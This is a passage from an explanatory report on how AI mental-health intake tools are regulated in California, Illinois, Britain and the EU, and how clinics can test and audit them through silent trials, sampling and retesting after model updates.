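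A clinic should keep the full conversation, the summary as the clinician saw it, the software version, and the time she spent on the case. Without these records, nobody can tell whether the model left a sentence out of the summary or the clinician missed it.

### California

California has the most detailed rules. The union's complaint against Kaiser quotes the state's wording for many of them, though the union has an interest in how regulators interpret these statutes.

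The Health and Safety Code, as quoted by NUHW, requires health plans to offer telephone triage at any hour, with a wait of no more than 30 minutes. Triage means assessing someone's symptoms to determine how urgently they need care, and only a doctor, a registered nurse or another qualified and trained health professional may do it. Unlicensed staff may ask questions on a professional's behalf, but may not use the answers to assess or advise the person or to decide when the person needs to be seen.

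This rule is about "an unlicensed staff person", and a computer program isn't one. The text quoted in the complaint doesn't settle whether software could make a decision that the law forbids a receptionist to make, though allowing that would be odd.

A separate section does cover software. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill in 2024 to regulate AI in utilization review, the process by which a health plan decides whether care is medically necessary (BenefitsPRO, 2024). The section applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so a plan can't avoid the rules by showing that its form only adds up scores. The tool must not replace clinicians' decisions or deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity.

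It is unclear whether intake counts as utilization review. The section opens by describing plans that review "requests by providers", but Ray made the request himself. A plan could argue that it isn't reviewing a request when its intake form suggests an app to a new patient. The union argues that the suggestion determines which covered care the patient can get. Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told Romeo that California law requires a licensed professional to decide what level of care a patient needs. The state regulator may indicate which reading it accepts when it decides the Kaiser complaint.

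AB 1979, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, will give clinics their own rule from 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires clinics and other health facilities to take "reasonable steps" so that licensed professionals can exercise independent judgment when AI informs their care. Clinics may not use AI to perform, on its own, any clinical function that legally requires a licence, or to direct unlicensed staff in such a function. A clinic therefore can't get round the law by having a receptionist read out the software's decision.

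AB 1979 might not have protected Ray. A licensed clinician made the decision, and the act doesn't specify how much time or information she needs. Its enforcement provisions mention licensing boards and enforcement agencies but give patients no new right to sue. The act also applies only to AI, which California's statutes generally define as a system that can "infer" from its input how to generate outputs. A fixed questionnaire algorithm may fall outside that definition, although it could make the same decision.

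A companion law, SB 503, may be more useful to buyers. From January, developers of AI that supports clinical decisions must give clinics a statement of its intended uses and known risks, and documents on its training data, how they evaluated it and how to monitor it. The law is mainly about biased effects on particular groups, so it doesn't clearly entitle a clinic to know how often summaries omit information. Reed Smith notes that developers are now generally unwilling to provide this kind of documentation.

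### The bills that Newsom vetoed

Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that labour unions won on seven of the nine AI bills they pushed for. Newsom vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers.

One of these bills, AB 2575, addressed the excuse that Ray's developer would use. According to the bill's digest in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), existing law already stops a company from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that a clinician's failure to override the AI was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the link between the company's mistake and the injury. AB 2575 would have removed that defence for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system. These defendants could still have presented evidence that the clinician shared the blame or that they themselves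 had taken reasonable precautions.

The bill would also have stopped employers from punishing a worker solely for overriding the software or relying on it. National Nurses United (2026) argued that developers shouldn't be able to scapegoat the health worker who used their tool.

Newsom objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). This objection is weaker than it seems, because under the final text the commissioner would not have had to determine whether a worker had met the standard of care. But in practice it might be hard to tell whether an employer had punished a nurse for the override or for being wrong. The veto message didn't discuss the liability clause, so Newsom's view of it is unknown.

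He also vetoed SB 903, which would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required professional judgment to interpret the result. He thought its restrictions were too broad, particularly the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening results.

For Ray, nobody can blame the software alone, but the developer and the clinic can both still blame the clinician. A clinic that wants to avoid this should settle who is responsible in the contract. The developer could accept responsibility for omissions from the summary, and the clinic could promise its staff not to discipline them for reasonable overrides.

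### Illinois

Illinois went further than California in August 2025, when it passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Licensed therapists may use AI for administration and for support such as keeping records, but they may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, detect clients' emotions or mental states, or communicate therapeutically with clients. A professional must review and approve any treatment plan written by AI. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

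The act leaves it unclear whether a language model may conduct intake interviews. A form that asks for Ray's address and insurance number is administrative. But the act's definition of therapeutic communication includes direct interaction with clients to understand their thoughts, emotions or experiences, which fairly describes a language model asking Ray what happened after his divorce. The developer could reply that the model is only collecting a history for the therapist. A cautious clinic in Chicago would probably choose a fixed questionnaire, even though it might miss more.

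### Britain

NICE lists Limbic Access as a Class IIa medical device and Wysa's Digital Referral Assistant as Class I. Manufacturers of most Class I devices declare their own compliance with the rules, whereas an independent approved body has to assess a Class IIa device. The two chatbots collect much the same questionnaires, but Limbic's report also includes risk levels and predicted diagnoses, which probably explains its higher class. A device's class mostly reflects how much the manufacturer claims the product can do, so a lower class does not show that a product is safer.

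One clinical expert told NICE's committee that the companies are responsible for managing clinical risk, by complying with the NHS's Digital Clinical Safety Assurance process. But the service has duties too. NHS standard DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that deploys the software. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of possible hazards and record how it has reduced them. Before signing a contract, a manager should check the developer's hazard log for an entry about summaries that omit a suicide attempt, because a missing entry may mean the developer hasn't considered that risk.

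The committee assumed that a clinician makes the judgments when it rated the risk as low, but NICE itself describes Limbic Access as guiding people to the right service through conversation and "clinical decision making". Whether a clinician makes the final decision depends on how each service uses the tool, which neither the manufacturer nor NICE controls.

### The European Union

The EU would probably put both chatbots in a higher class. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It moves up to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A developer whose tool reports suicide risk could find it hard to argue for Class IIa.

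The device class also matters under the EU's AI Act, which treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. A tool that decides which patients get a call today comes close to emergency triage, even though ordinary outpatient intake isn't emergency care.

High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, records, accuracy and human oversight. The act originally applied these requirements from August 2026 to the systems on the list and from August 2027 to medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A clinic should ask its vendor which date it is working towards and why.

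European data protection law may offer patients more immediate protection. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect a person, and the restrictions are tighter for health data. Where such decisions are lawful, the person can generally contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a clinic whose staff approve nearly every recommendation without reviewing it might not be able to claim that a human decided. The UK rewrote its version of this law in 2025, and the test there is whether human involvement was "meaningful".

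### Where gathering information becomes deciding

All of these rules give software more freedom to gather information than to make decisions, but they set different limits.

| What the tool does | How the rules treat it |
|---|---|
| Records answers or books the appointment a patient picks | Largely uncontroversial |
| Adds up the PHQ-9 | Common practice, though California's definition of clinical counselling lists scoring tests as part of assessment |
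| Asks its own follow-up questions | Unclear in Illinois |
| Writes the handover summary | Looks like record-keeping, but somebody or something has to choose what to leave out |
| Suggests how urgent the case is | Decision support under California's new law, and at least Class IIa in the EU |
| Sends someone to self-help before any clinician has seen the case | Against NHS England's rules, and probably unlawful in Illinois if it amounts to a treatment decision. Disputed in California |

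The mistake in Ray's case occurred in the summary, where the law is least clear. AB 1979 exempts documentation that "does not involve the application of professional judgment", and its definition of decision support excludes some preparation for a visit. A developer could fairly say that a summary fits either description. But a trained clinician writing Ray's summary would have used her judgment to decide that 2021 mattered. If a model leaves it out, the omission amounts to a judgment that it didn't matter, whatever the contract calls the product.

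A more practical rule is for the clinic to treat any software output as part of a decision if an unchecked error in it could delay or deny someone's care. This would cover summaries and urgency ratings but not appointment reminders.

### Does clinician review work?

Experiments suggest that having a clinician review the result is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, though developers, clinics and regulators all tend to offer it as the answer to these worries.

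Jacobs and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for invented patients, sometimes with a recommendation from a machine-learning tool. The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices, as judged by an expert consensus. When a wrong recommendation came with a brief, easily understood explanation, clinicians did significantly worse than without any help. An explanation can evidently make bad advice more persuasive, so a clinic shouldn't assume that software is safe because it explains its recommendations.

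The effect also occurs outside psychiatry. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and showing them what the model had based its answer on did not significantly help.

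Experience offers some protection against being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that the radiologists believed came from AI. The very experienced ones classified about 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for the inexperienced ones. A service therefore takes a considerable risk if it has its most junior staff check intake recommendations because the work seems routine.

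In all three experiments, clinicians could in principle have seen from the evidence in front of them that the advice was wrong. Ray's clinician, by contrast, had a fluent summary with a sentence missing. Reviewers may well catch even fewer omissions than wrong recommendations, though none of the experiments tested this.

A real review most obviously requires time. A thorough AI interview might run to 60 messages of 40 words each, or 2,400 words, which takes about ten minutes to read. For a service with 10,000 referrals a year, that is nearly 1,700 hours, roughly the working year of one full-time clinician. Spending two minutes on each summary instead would take about 330 hours. Reading only what the patient typed might take half as long as reading everything, and would have been enough to find Ray's sentence.

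The clinician should see the patient's own words and the list of unassessed topics before the summary. She should see the tool's urgency rating only after she has recorded her own. She would then have to explain any difference between the two ratings instead of just clicking "approve".

Finally, she needs the power to act on what she finds. An override does little good if the next free appointment is three weeks away for everyone, so the service has to keep some urgent places open. She also shouldn't have to justify every override to a manager who wants shorter reviews. California's vetoed AB 2575 would have given clinicians some legal protection here. The EU's AI Act similarly requires that people who oversee high-risk systems have the competence, training and authority to do so, and that they be able to disregard the output.

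### The case against strict rules

Opponents argue that these laws would keep useful tools away from patients. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Romeo that medicine needs "room for safe experimentation" under supervision, and that rules shouldn't prevent current practice from changing. David Simon of the California Hospital Association said AB 2575 would undermine the many ways AI can improve care, including its affordability and clinicians' wellbeing. Kaiser and others signed a letter against the bill.

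The argument deserves an answer, even though hospitals and Kaiser have an obvious interest in avoiding liability. The 1,700 hours of careful reading in the example above would be enough time for more than 2,200 assessments of 45 minutes each, so patients will wait longer unless the service hires another clinician. Strict rules could also push clinics back to rushed phone calls and paper forms, which miss a great deal and which hardly anyone audits. A death on a waiting list is as serious as a death after software misjudges a patient, but only the second is likely to lead to a new law.

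The argument is stronger against SB 903 as Newsom understood it. Requiring a professional to approve every routine screening score would take up clinicians' time on many people who score 2 on the PHQ-9 and only want a leaflet. The argument is weaker against the liability clause in AB 2575, which wouldn't have delayed any appointments. That clause might have made developers more cautious or their products more expensive, but it would also have given them a reason to find out how often their summaries leave things out.

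AB 1979 suggests that a compromise is possible. Farouk's *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, an appeal to legislators on behalf of the California Hospital Association, argued that the bill failed to separate AI that informs clinical decisions from other uses. The association later dropped its opposition, and its *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* lists the bill as "Neutral as Amended". The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses many of the state's therapists, supported the bill, according to its *Bill Analysis* (2026).

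A sensible rule would let software bring an appointment forward, or put a case at the top of a clinician's list, without anyone's permission. The software would need a clinician's approval to turn someone away, offer less care than they asked for, or make them wait longer than usual. California's rule for health plans is already somewhat similar, because it forbids software to deny, delay or modify care but not to approve it. The proposed rule isn't perfect, since moving one person up the queue moves others down, but it would reserve clinicians' time for preventing the mistakes that are most likely to hurt someone.

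### What patients should know

Current law requires clinics to tell patients little about AI. When generative AI writes a message about a patient's health, California generally requires the message to say so and explain how to reach a human, according to the digest in GovBuddy's text of AB 1979. This rule doesn't cover a fixed questionnaire algorithm, which isn't generative. Since January 2026 the state has also banned AI from using titles or phrases that imply it is a licensed professional, according to HLB's *California's AB 489 Signed into Law*. The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to make clear that people are dealing with AI.

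Knowing that it was AI would not have helped Ray much. He needed to know that a clinician would read a summary instead of his own words, and that nobody would read anything until the next day. A clinic could tell him all this on the first screen:

> A computer program will ask you questions and write a summary. Nobody is reading your answers as you type. A clinician will read them and the summary by 5 p.m. tomorrow and decide how soon we see you. The program can only suggest how soon that should be. You can check and correct the summary before we send it. You can ring this number to talk to a person instead, and you won't lose your place in the queue.

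The notice has to be true, and ensuring that is harder than writing it. If clinicians read only the summary, the notice must say so. If reviews stop at weekends, the notice can't promise a review "tomorrow" on a Friday. A service should check the notice whenever it changes its software or staffing, because patients will use it to decide what to disclose and whether to wait for a call.

The phone number also has to lead to someone who can do more than read out the same questionnaire. One of the new Californian laws will require large businesses to give people access to human customer service from January, but Reed Smith notes exceptions for certain hospital communications.

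Patients who disagree with the result need a way to contest it, and the formal routes may not cover their case. Californians can ask for an independent medical review when their health plan denies, delays or modifies care because it considers the care medically unnecessary. But a patient steered by software towards a self-care app may have received only a suggestion, not a denial, and so may have nothing to appeal. The clinic should therefore treat "I think I need more than this" as an appeal, even if the software issued no denial. A second clinician should review the case within a fixed time, say two working days, or the same day if the patient mentions any danger. This clinician should read the patient's original answers, because relying on the summary alone would probably repeat the first clinician's mistake.

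Patients should also be able to get a copy of their answers, the summary and the recommendation. If an investigation finds that information was lost between them, the clinic should tell the patient without waiting for a complaint. Ray presumably believes that a clinician read what he typed about 2021 and thought it didn't matter.

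## Testing an intake system before and after launch

Ray's clinic learned only because he nearly died that its software could leave a suicide attempt out of a summary. The clinic could have found this out before launch by entering a few dozen invented histories and reading the summaries. Services have to do much of this testing themselves because little of the published evidence on intake tools covers the mistakes that matter most. The clearest example is NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025), the guidance under which NHS Talking Therapies services may use Limbic Access and Wysa's Digital Referral Assistant.

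### NICE's conditional approval

In July 2025 NICE approved the two chatbots for three years, for people aged 16 and over, and only for gathering information before a clinician's assessment. Each product needs the usual regulatory approvals, and its maker has to collect more evidence while services use it. The makers had six months to confirm that they had arranged to collect this evidence, and they must report to NICE every year and submit their results at the end of the three years. NICE can withdraw the guidance if they don't. A third product, AskFirst, got no recommendation because its maker sent no information and the reviewers found none.

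The NICE committee had 10 sources of evidence for Limbic Access and three for Wysa. *Digital front door technologies to pre-assess people before assessment* (Fleeman, Mahon and colleagues, 2026), the review NICE relied on, found that only two of the 13 were peer-reviewed studies with a relevant comparison, both about Limbic. Wysa's three sources were the company's own answers to NICE's questions. The quality and accuracy of the information collected came first on NICE's list of outcomes, but the review found no relevant evidence on either. NICE therefore approved the tools without evidence that they collect details a therapist might overlook.

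NICE's committee nevertheless judged the risk to be low because a clinician still assesses the patient afterwards, people can refer themselves in other ways, and the companies said their software doesn't automatically exclude anyone. It also cited users' high satisfaction. The clinician's assessment is a safeguard as long as she doesn't rely too heavily on the summary. Satisfaction is not evidence of safety, since Ray might well have rated the chatbot highly on the day he used it. Fleeman and colleagues found no reports of harm, but without data on accuracy nobody could know how many urgent cases the tools had missed.

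The economic case was easy to make because the tools are cheap. Even if they saved no time, a gain of only 0.0003 quality-adjusted life years per referral (about two and a half hours in full health) would justify the licence fee. But a rare but serious harm could cancel out such a small benefit. If one patient in 10,000 lost three healthy years because of the software, the average loss per referral would also be 0.0003. A study that measures only averages could easily miss that harm.

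In its evidence generation plan, NICE lists three gaps that the companies must fill before it can recommend routine use: the quality of the information and its effect on the assessment, the effect on clinical decisions and patients' quality of life, and the effect on services' workload and costs. It treats completion rates and users' experience as helpful but not essential. Completion rates seem essential, though, because people who give up halfway are the ones a service is least likely to hear from again.

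### Results since the guidance

The most informative study NICE listed compares Limbic Access with a version of the same chatbot that has no AI support, so any difference between the two groups should come from the AI, not from having a chatbot on the website. Limbic sponsors the trial. *Evaluate Treatment Outcomes For AI-Enabled Information Collection Tool For Clinical Assessments*, Tundra Space's copy of the trial's registration, lists an enrolment of 5,400 and a completion date of December 2025, but NICE reported that the trial had ended in December 2024 without public results.

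Limbic has since published a survey in which 131 practitioners at nine Talking Therapies services compared their recent assessments with and without the chatbot's report (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026, *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*). With the report, the clinicians felt better, found the tasks easier and had to concentrate less. Each clinician rated both kinds of assessment, so the result can't come from happier clinicians using the chatbot more. But people who refer themselves through Limbic tend to have slightly milder problems, which could make their assessments easier even without the report. The survey also didn't check whether the assessments were right.

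*Real world testing of an artificial intelligence conversational agent* reports a randomised trial of Wysa's support app, not its intake tool, with people in London who were waiting for Talking Therapies treatment. The researchers screened 2,161 patients and ended up with 76 in the trial, which shows how hard it is to recruit people who are unwell and have little to gain from taking part.

Regulators are still working out how to judge such products. On 23 November 2026, NICE and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, opened applications for a scheme to work on this with developers, clinicians and patients (MHRA, *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation*, 2026). A manager who has to choose a tool this winter will have to do so without the scheme's findings.

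A device licence does not prove that a tool works. According to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026), researchers found that only three of the 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

### Start with the promises

The first step is to collect everything the service and the vendor tell patients on the website, in the chatbot's opening message and in the sales brochure. The next is to choose, for each promise, a numerical measure that could show it to be false.

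| What patients read | What to measure |
|---|---|
| "A clinician will read your answers by 5 p.m. tomorrow" | The share of referrals in which a clinician opened the patient's own answers by then, with weekends counted separately |
| "Your clinician will have the information they need" | The share of important facts from an independent interview that also appear in the summary, with past suicide attempts counted separately |
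| "We will contact you quickly if you need urgent help" | The share of urgent cases the tool flags, the number of false alarms a week, and the time from flag to call |
| "You can ring us instead and keep your place" | The difference in waiting time between callers and chatbot users with similar needs |
| "We will find the right treatment for you" | The share of patients who start the recommended treatment and don't have to change it because it was unsuitable |

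The service should decide what result would be good enough before it sees any data, because almost any figure looks acceptable once it has bought the software. It should also avoid combining the measures into one score. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of AI triage for fever in Nigerian primary care, argues that a model can look "100% safe" on a conventional measure and still systematically under-triage. In its test, one model was best for catching emergencies, another for sparing an overstretched health system, and a third for balancing the two.

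### Run it silently

In a silent trial, the software processes real patients as they arrive, but the clinicians treating them don't see its output. The service can compare the software's recommendations with what staff decided, and a bad recommendation can't affect anyone's care.

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) show in *The silent trial* why this is worth doing. Their model read ultrasound images of babies' kidneys and predicted which babies would need surgery. In the original test its AUC was 0.90. When they ran it silently on new patients at their hospital in Toronto, the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and it classed every kidney as obstructed. The main cause was that the new images had a different file format, though the babies were also somewhat younger. After the researchers fixed the format problem, the AUC rose to about 0.85, and it was above 0.90 in a second silent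 trial.

An intake tool could fail for equally mundane reasons. If a clinic's web form numbers the PHQ-9 answers from 1 to 4 but the software is designed for 0 to 3, every patient's score will be nine points too high. A vendor's demonstration wouldn't reveal this because the vendor would use its own form.

A silent trial also tests the tool on real patients' accounts, which often lack the decisive detail, as *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) points out.

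Software that reads referral letters can be tested in the background without involving patients, but a chatbot needs patients to talk to it. The closest a clinic can get to a background test is to have volunteers use the chatbot and then go through intake as usual with a clinician who hasn't seen its report. The clinic should tell volunteers that they will have to answer some questions twice. If someone types that she plans to kill herself tonight, a second clinician, who has no part in the comparison, has to receive an alert and act on it.

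The trial needs to last long enough to include a reasonable number of urgent cases. A service that sees 300 a year would see about 46 in eight weeks. If the tool caught 41 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 77% to 95%. That range is narrow enough to rule out a terrible tool, but too wide to show which of two decent tools is better.

Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found no formal guidelines for silent trials and huge variation in their methods. Some trials reported measures of no clinical use. But the practice is spreading in the NHS. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how an NHS trust first ran its software without showing radiologists the results, then used the findings to prepare its safety case under DCB0160,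 which also applies to services that deploy an intake tool.

*High Time for Pathology AI* explains that a silent trial can reveal technical failures and wrong answers, but not whether the software saves time or changes clinicians' decisions, because nobody has acted on its output yet.

### Compare both with an independent assessment

The silent trial shows whether the tool and the clinician agree about Dawn, but it doesn't show whether either is right. Ordinary clinicians miss so many anxiety disorders that their diagnoses are a poor standard for judging software.

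Limbic's advertised accuracy illustrates the problem. Limbic's *Improving the Quality of Clinical Assessments in Talking Therapies Through Machine Learning* reports that the "actual diagnosis", presumably the one in the patient's record, was one of the model's top two suggestions about 93% of the time. If a clinician had recorded Dawn's problem as depression and the model had put depression first, this would have counted as a success.

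NICE suggests a better design for testing any tool that proposes diagnoses. The study would compare clinicians working alone with clinicians who can see the tool's suggestions, and judge both against a recognised structured interview such as the Mini-International Neuropsychiatric Interview. The interviewer shouldn't know what the tool or the other clinicians concluded. This design tests what patients will get, a clinician using software, and it can reveal cases in which the software's suggestions led a clinician to abandon a correct diagnosis.

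A service can't afford to give every patient a diagnostic interview, but interviewing 150 or 200 would show whether the tool regularly misses a common problem such as social anxiety. The sample has to include people the tool classified as well or not urgent. The interview doesn't establish how soon someone needs help, so two clinicians should also rate urgency separately and discuss any cases where they disagree.

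### Launch in stages, with other routes open

A service with several clinics can introduce the tool at a few of them at a time, in random order. Every clinic eventually gets the tool, and those still waiting provide a fair comparison. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. NICE suggests following people who use the tool and a similar group who don't, and mentions the stepped-wedge trial as a practical alternative. NICE's suggested design is easier to run but needs statistical adjustments, because people with severe symptoms may be more likely to come through a GP.

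Even a good result is hard to interpret without random assignment. On the company page *Conversational AI facilitates mental health assessments*, Limbic reports that the share of patients who reliably recovered rose from 47.1% to 48.9% at services with its chatbot and fell from 48.3% to 46.9% at services without it. Of the 3.2 percentage point difference between these changes, 1.4 points come from the decline at the other services. The chatbot can't have caused that decline, though it may have protected its own users from whatever did.

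The telephone, the paper form and the GP's letter must remain available permanently. In its scope for the assessment, NICE also wanted people to be able to share the details of their problems only with the clinician, and to know when they are dealing with AI. A service should test the routes that avoid the chatbot as well as the software. For example, a member of staff can ring at lunchtime on a Monday, say she doesn't want to use the chatbot, and see how long it takes to get an appointment.

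### Audit the people it cleared

After launch, staff will quickly notice false alarms because they have to deal with them. Missed cases are much harder to find. In the earlier example of a service with 10,000 referrals a year, 30 of the 8,760 people the tool classed as non-urgent were in fact urgent.

Suppose the manager doesn't know about the 30 and has a clinician check 300 of the 8,760 at random. Each person has about a 99.66% chance of being non-urgent. The chance that all 300 are non-urgent, and the audit finds nothing wrong, is 0.9966^300, or about 36%.

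If a random check of 300 of the 8,760 people finds no urgent cases, the manager can be fairly confident that the miss rate is below 1%, because a check that size would find none only about 5% of the time if 1% were urgent. But 1% of 8,760 is still 88 people. As a rule of thumb, when a check finds no misses, three divided by the number of people checked gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible.

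| People checked at random | Chance of finding none of the 30 | Missed cases still plausible if the check finds none | Staff time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | Up to about 260 | 25 hours |
| 300 | 36% | Up to about 88 | 75 hours |
| 1,000 | 3% | Up to about 26 | 250 hours |

Checking 1,000 people takes a long time, most of it spent on people who are fine. Checking where mistakes are likely is more efficient. Suppose 600 of the 8,760 fell just short of being flagged, and 20 of the 30 missed cases are among them. If the clinician checks 200 of these borderline cases and 100 of the others, she can expect to find about seven missed cases in the same 75 hours, compared with one in a purely random sample of 300. Seven cases are enough to look for a pattern, such as a question that people misread.

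But this sample is poor at estimating the total. Even if a check of 100 of the other 8,160 people found no missed cases, the group could still contain more than 200. The service therefore needs a random sample to estimate the overall rate and a targeted one to find faults. Besides near misses, the targeted sample should include people with several unassessed topics, people whose relatives have rung, and anyone who mentioned a past suicide attempt. The software can be wrong even when a score is far from the threshold, as Marcus's might be.

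The service should also follow up later crises. If it has a lawful arrangement for sharing data, it can ask the local crisis team and hospitals every month which of the people it cleared have since come to them, then read what those people originally typed. This covers all 8,760 people but requires reading only a few dozen records. A crisis in March doesn't prove that someone was in danger in January, and reviewers who know that a crisis followed tend to read warning signs into the earlier answers. Mixing in records of people who had no crisis, without telling the reviewers which are which, makes the judgement fairer. The check will still miss people who got through a crisis without contacting anyone.

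Whichever sample the service uses, the clinician has to call at least some of the people in it, because a transcript can't show what the software didn't ask about.

### What satisfaction scores hide

At least 89% of people who completed a referral through Limbic Access were satisfied with it overall, according to Fleeman and colleagues. This figure excludes people who started a referral but did not finish it. Suppose 1,000 people open a chatbot, 600 finish and 540 of those are satisfied. The satisfaction score is 90%, but only 54% of the people who started are known to be satisfied. The 400 who did not finish may have found help elsewhere or given up.

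| Measure | What a bad result may mean |
|---|---|
| People who abandon the form, and the question at which they stop | A question is too painful, too long or hard to understand |
| People the service turns away or sends elsewhere, and whether they arrive | The tool passes the problem on instead of solving it |
| Waits by first language, ethnicity, age, disability and referral route | Some patients get appointments faster because the software suits them |
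| Changes of therapist or level of care in the first two months | The first choice was wrong, or the summary misled the clinician |
| Recommendations that clinicians override, and in which direction | The tool is too cautious, too relaxed, or nobody is really checking it |

A service's records already contain most of these figures, except the number of abandoned forms, which the contract should require the vendor to supply. A manager who phones 20 of the people her service sent elsewhere would also learn something that NICE's committee could not find out.

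Nurses' feedback after launch is better evidence of unnecessary escalations than of missed emergencies. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a system that went live in June 2026. Nurses judged 17.8% of the cases it flagged to be unnecessary escalations and reported no more missed emergencies than before. A nurse reads each flagged case and can say whether it was urgent, but she can report a missed emergency only if she hears about it.

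A low override rate can mean that clinicians agree with the tool or that they approve its recommendations without reading much. To find out which, a service can ask a second clinician to rate a few dozen cases without seeing the tool's recommendations. If she disagrees with the tool in 15% of cases and her colleagues override it in 1%, they probably aren't reading much before they approve.

### Decide in advance when to stop

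*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in use, found little direct evidence on how health organisations monitor, change and retire their models. A service might avoid the subject because, by the time something goes wrong, staff depend on the tool and the manager who chose it has to admit a mistake. That admission is easier if the service agreed before launch on the conditions for changing or retiring the tool.

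The service should pause the tool immediately if a patient discloses a suicide plan and the disclosure never reaches a clinician, or if the alert system fails for even one evening. It should investigate within days if the number of flags falls suddenly, if twice as many people abandon the form in one language, or if an audit finds more missed cases than the service said it would accept. The service should name one person who can switch the tool off without asking the vendor or the finance director, and a deputy to cover that person's holidays.

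Switching off the chatbot is safe only if something can replace it. Staff should practise once, on a quiet morning, by going back to the web form and the telephone and contacting everyone who is halfway through the chatbot. A service that has paid for five years will be reluctant to stop using it. NICE advises services that are negotiating contract lengths and licence costs to bear in mind that its recommendation may change.

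### Retest when the model changes

A vendor can replace the language model behind a chatbot without changing anything that patients see. The triage tests showed that newer models aren't reliably safer. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) reports that test results for the most advanced models don't carry over to the smaller or compressed ones that a clinic may use, or from English to another language. The study is small, with 128 responses in one pair of languages, but its advice to test the exact model and language that patients will use is sensible.

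NICE requires the companies to tell it about significant changes that affect their studies, and wants researchers to record the specific version. Neither guarantees that a local manager will hear about an update. Her contract should require the company to notify her of any change to the model, its instructions or its thresholds, and give her the right to keep the old version until she has tested the new one.

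Software that rates or summarises existing answers is fairly simple to test. The service keeps about 200 past cases, with identifying details removed, and never shows them to the vendor. These should include every case in which the service has found a mistake so far. It runs each case through the old and new versions several times and compares the results case by case. Both versions may get 180 of the 200 right, yet the new one may have corrected 15 old mistakes and made 15 new ones. If the old mistakes were false alarms and the new ones are missed emergencies, the new version is more dangerous even though its accuracy is still 90%.

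If the new version passes, it should run silently beside the old one for a few weeks before patients depend on it. The service should then audit more cases than usual for the first month.

The Indian system's design makes testing easier. A language model extracts the symptoms, and a separate set of written rules decides what counts as an emergency, so staff can trace a mistake to a particular step. Clinicians have added 48 rules themselves without waiting for engineers, which helps when someone spots a danger. But each new rule can also cause false alarms, so it is worth a quick test on the old cases.

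Past cases are much less useful for testing a model that conducts the interview, because a new version may ask Dawn something the old one never asked, and her transcript won't contain an answer. The service needs people or simulated patients to answer from written histories, which include details they reveal only if the model asks. Staff could write 30 of these histories in a week. One should be based on Dawn, who shouldn't mention the blushing unless the model asks why she eats in her car.
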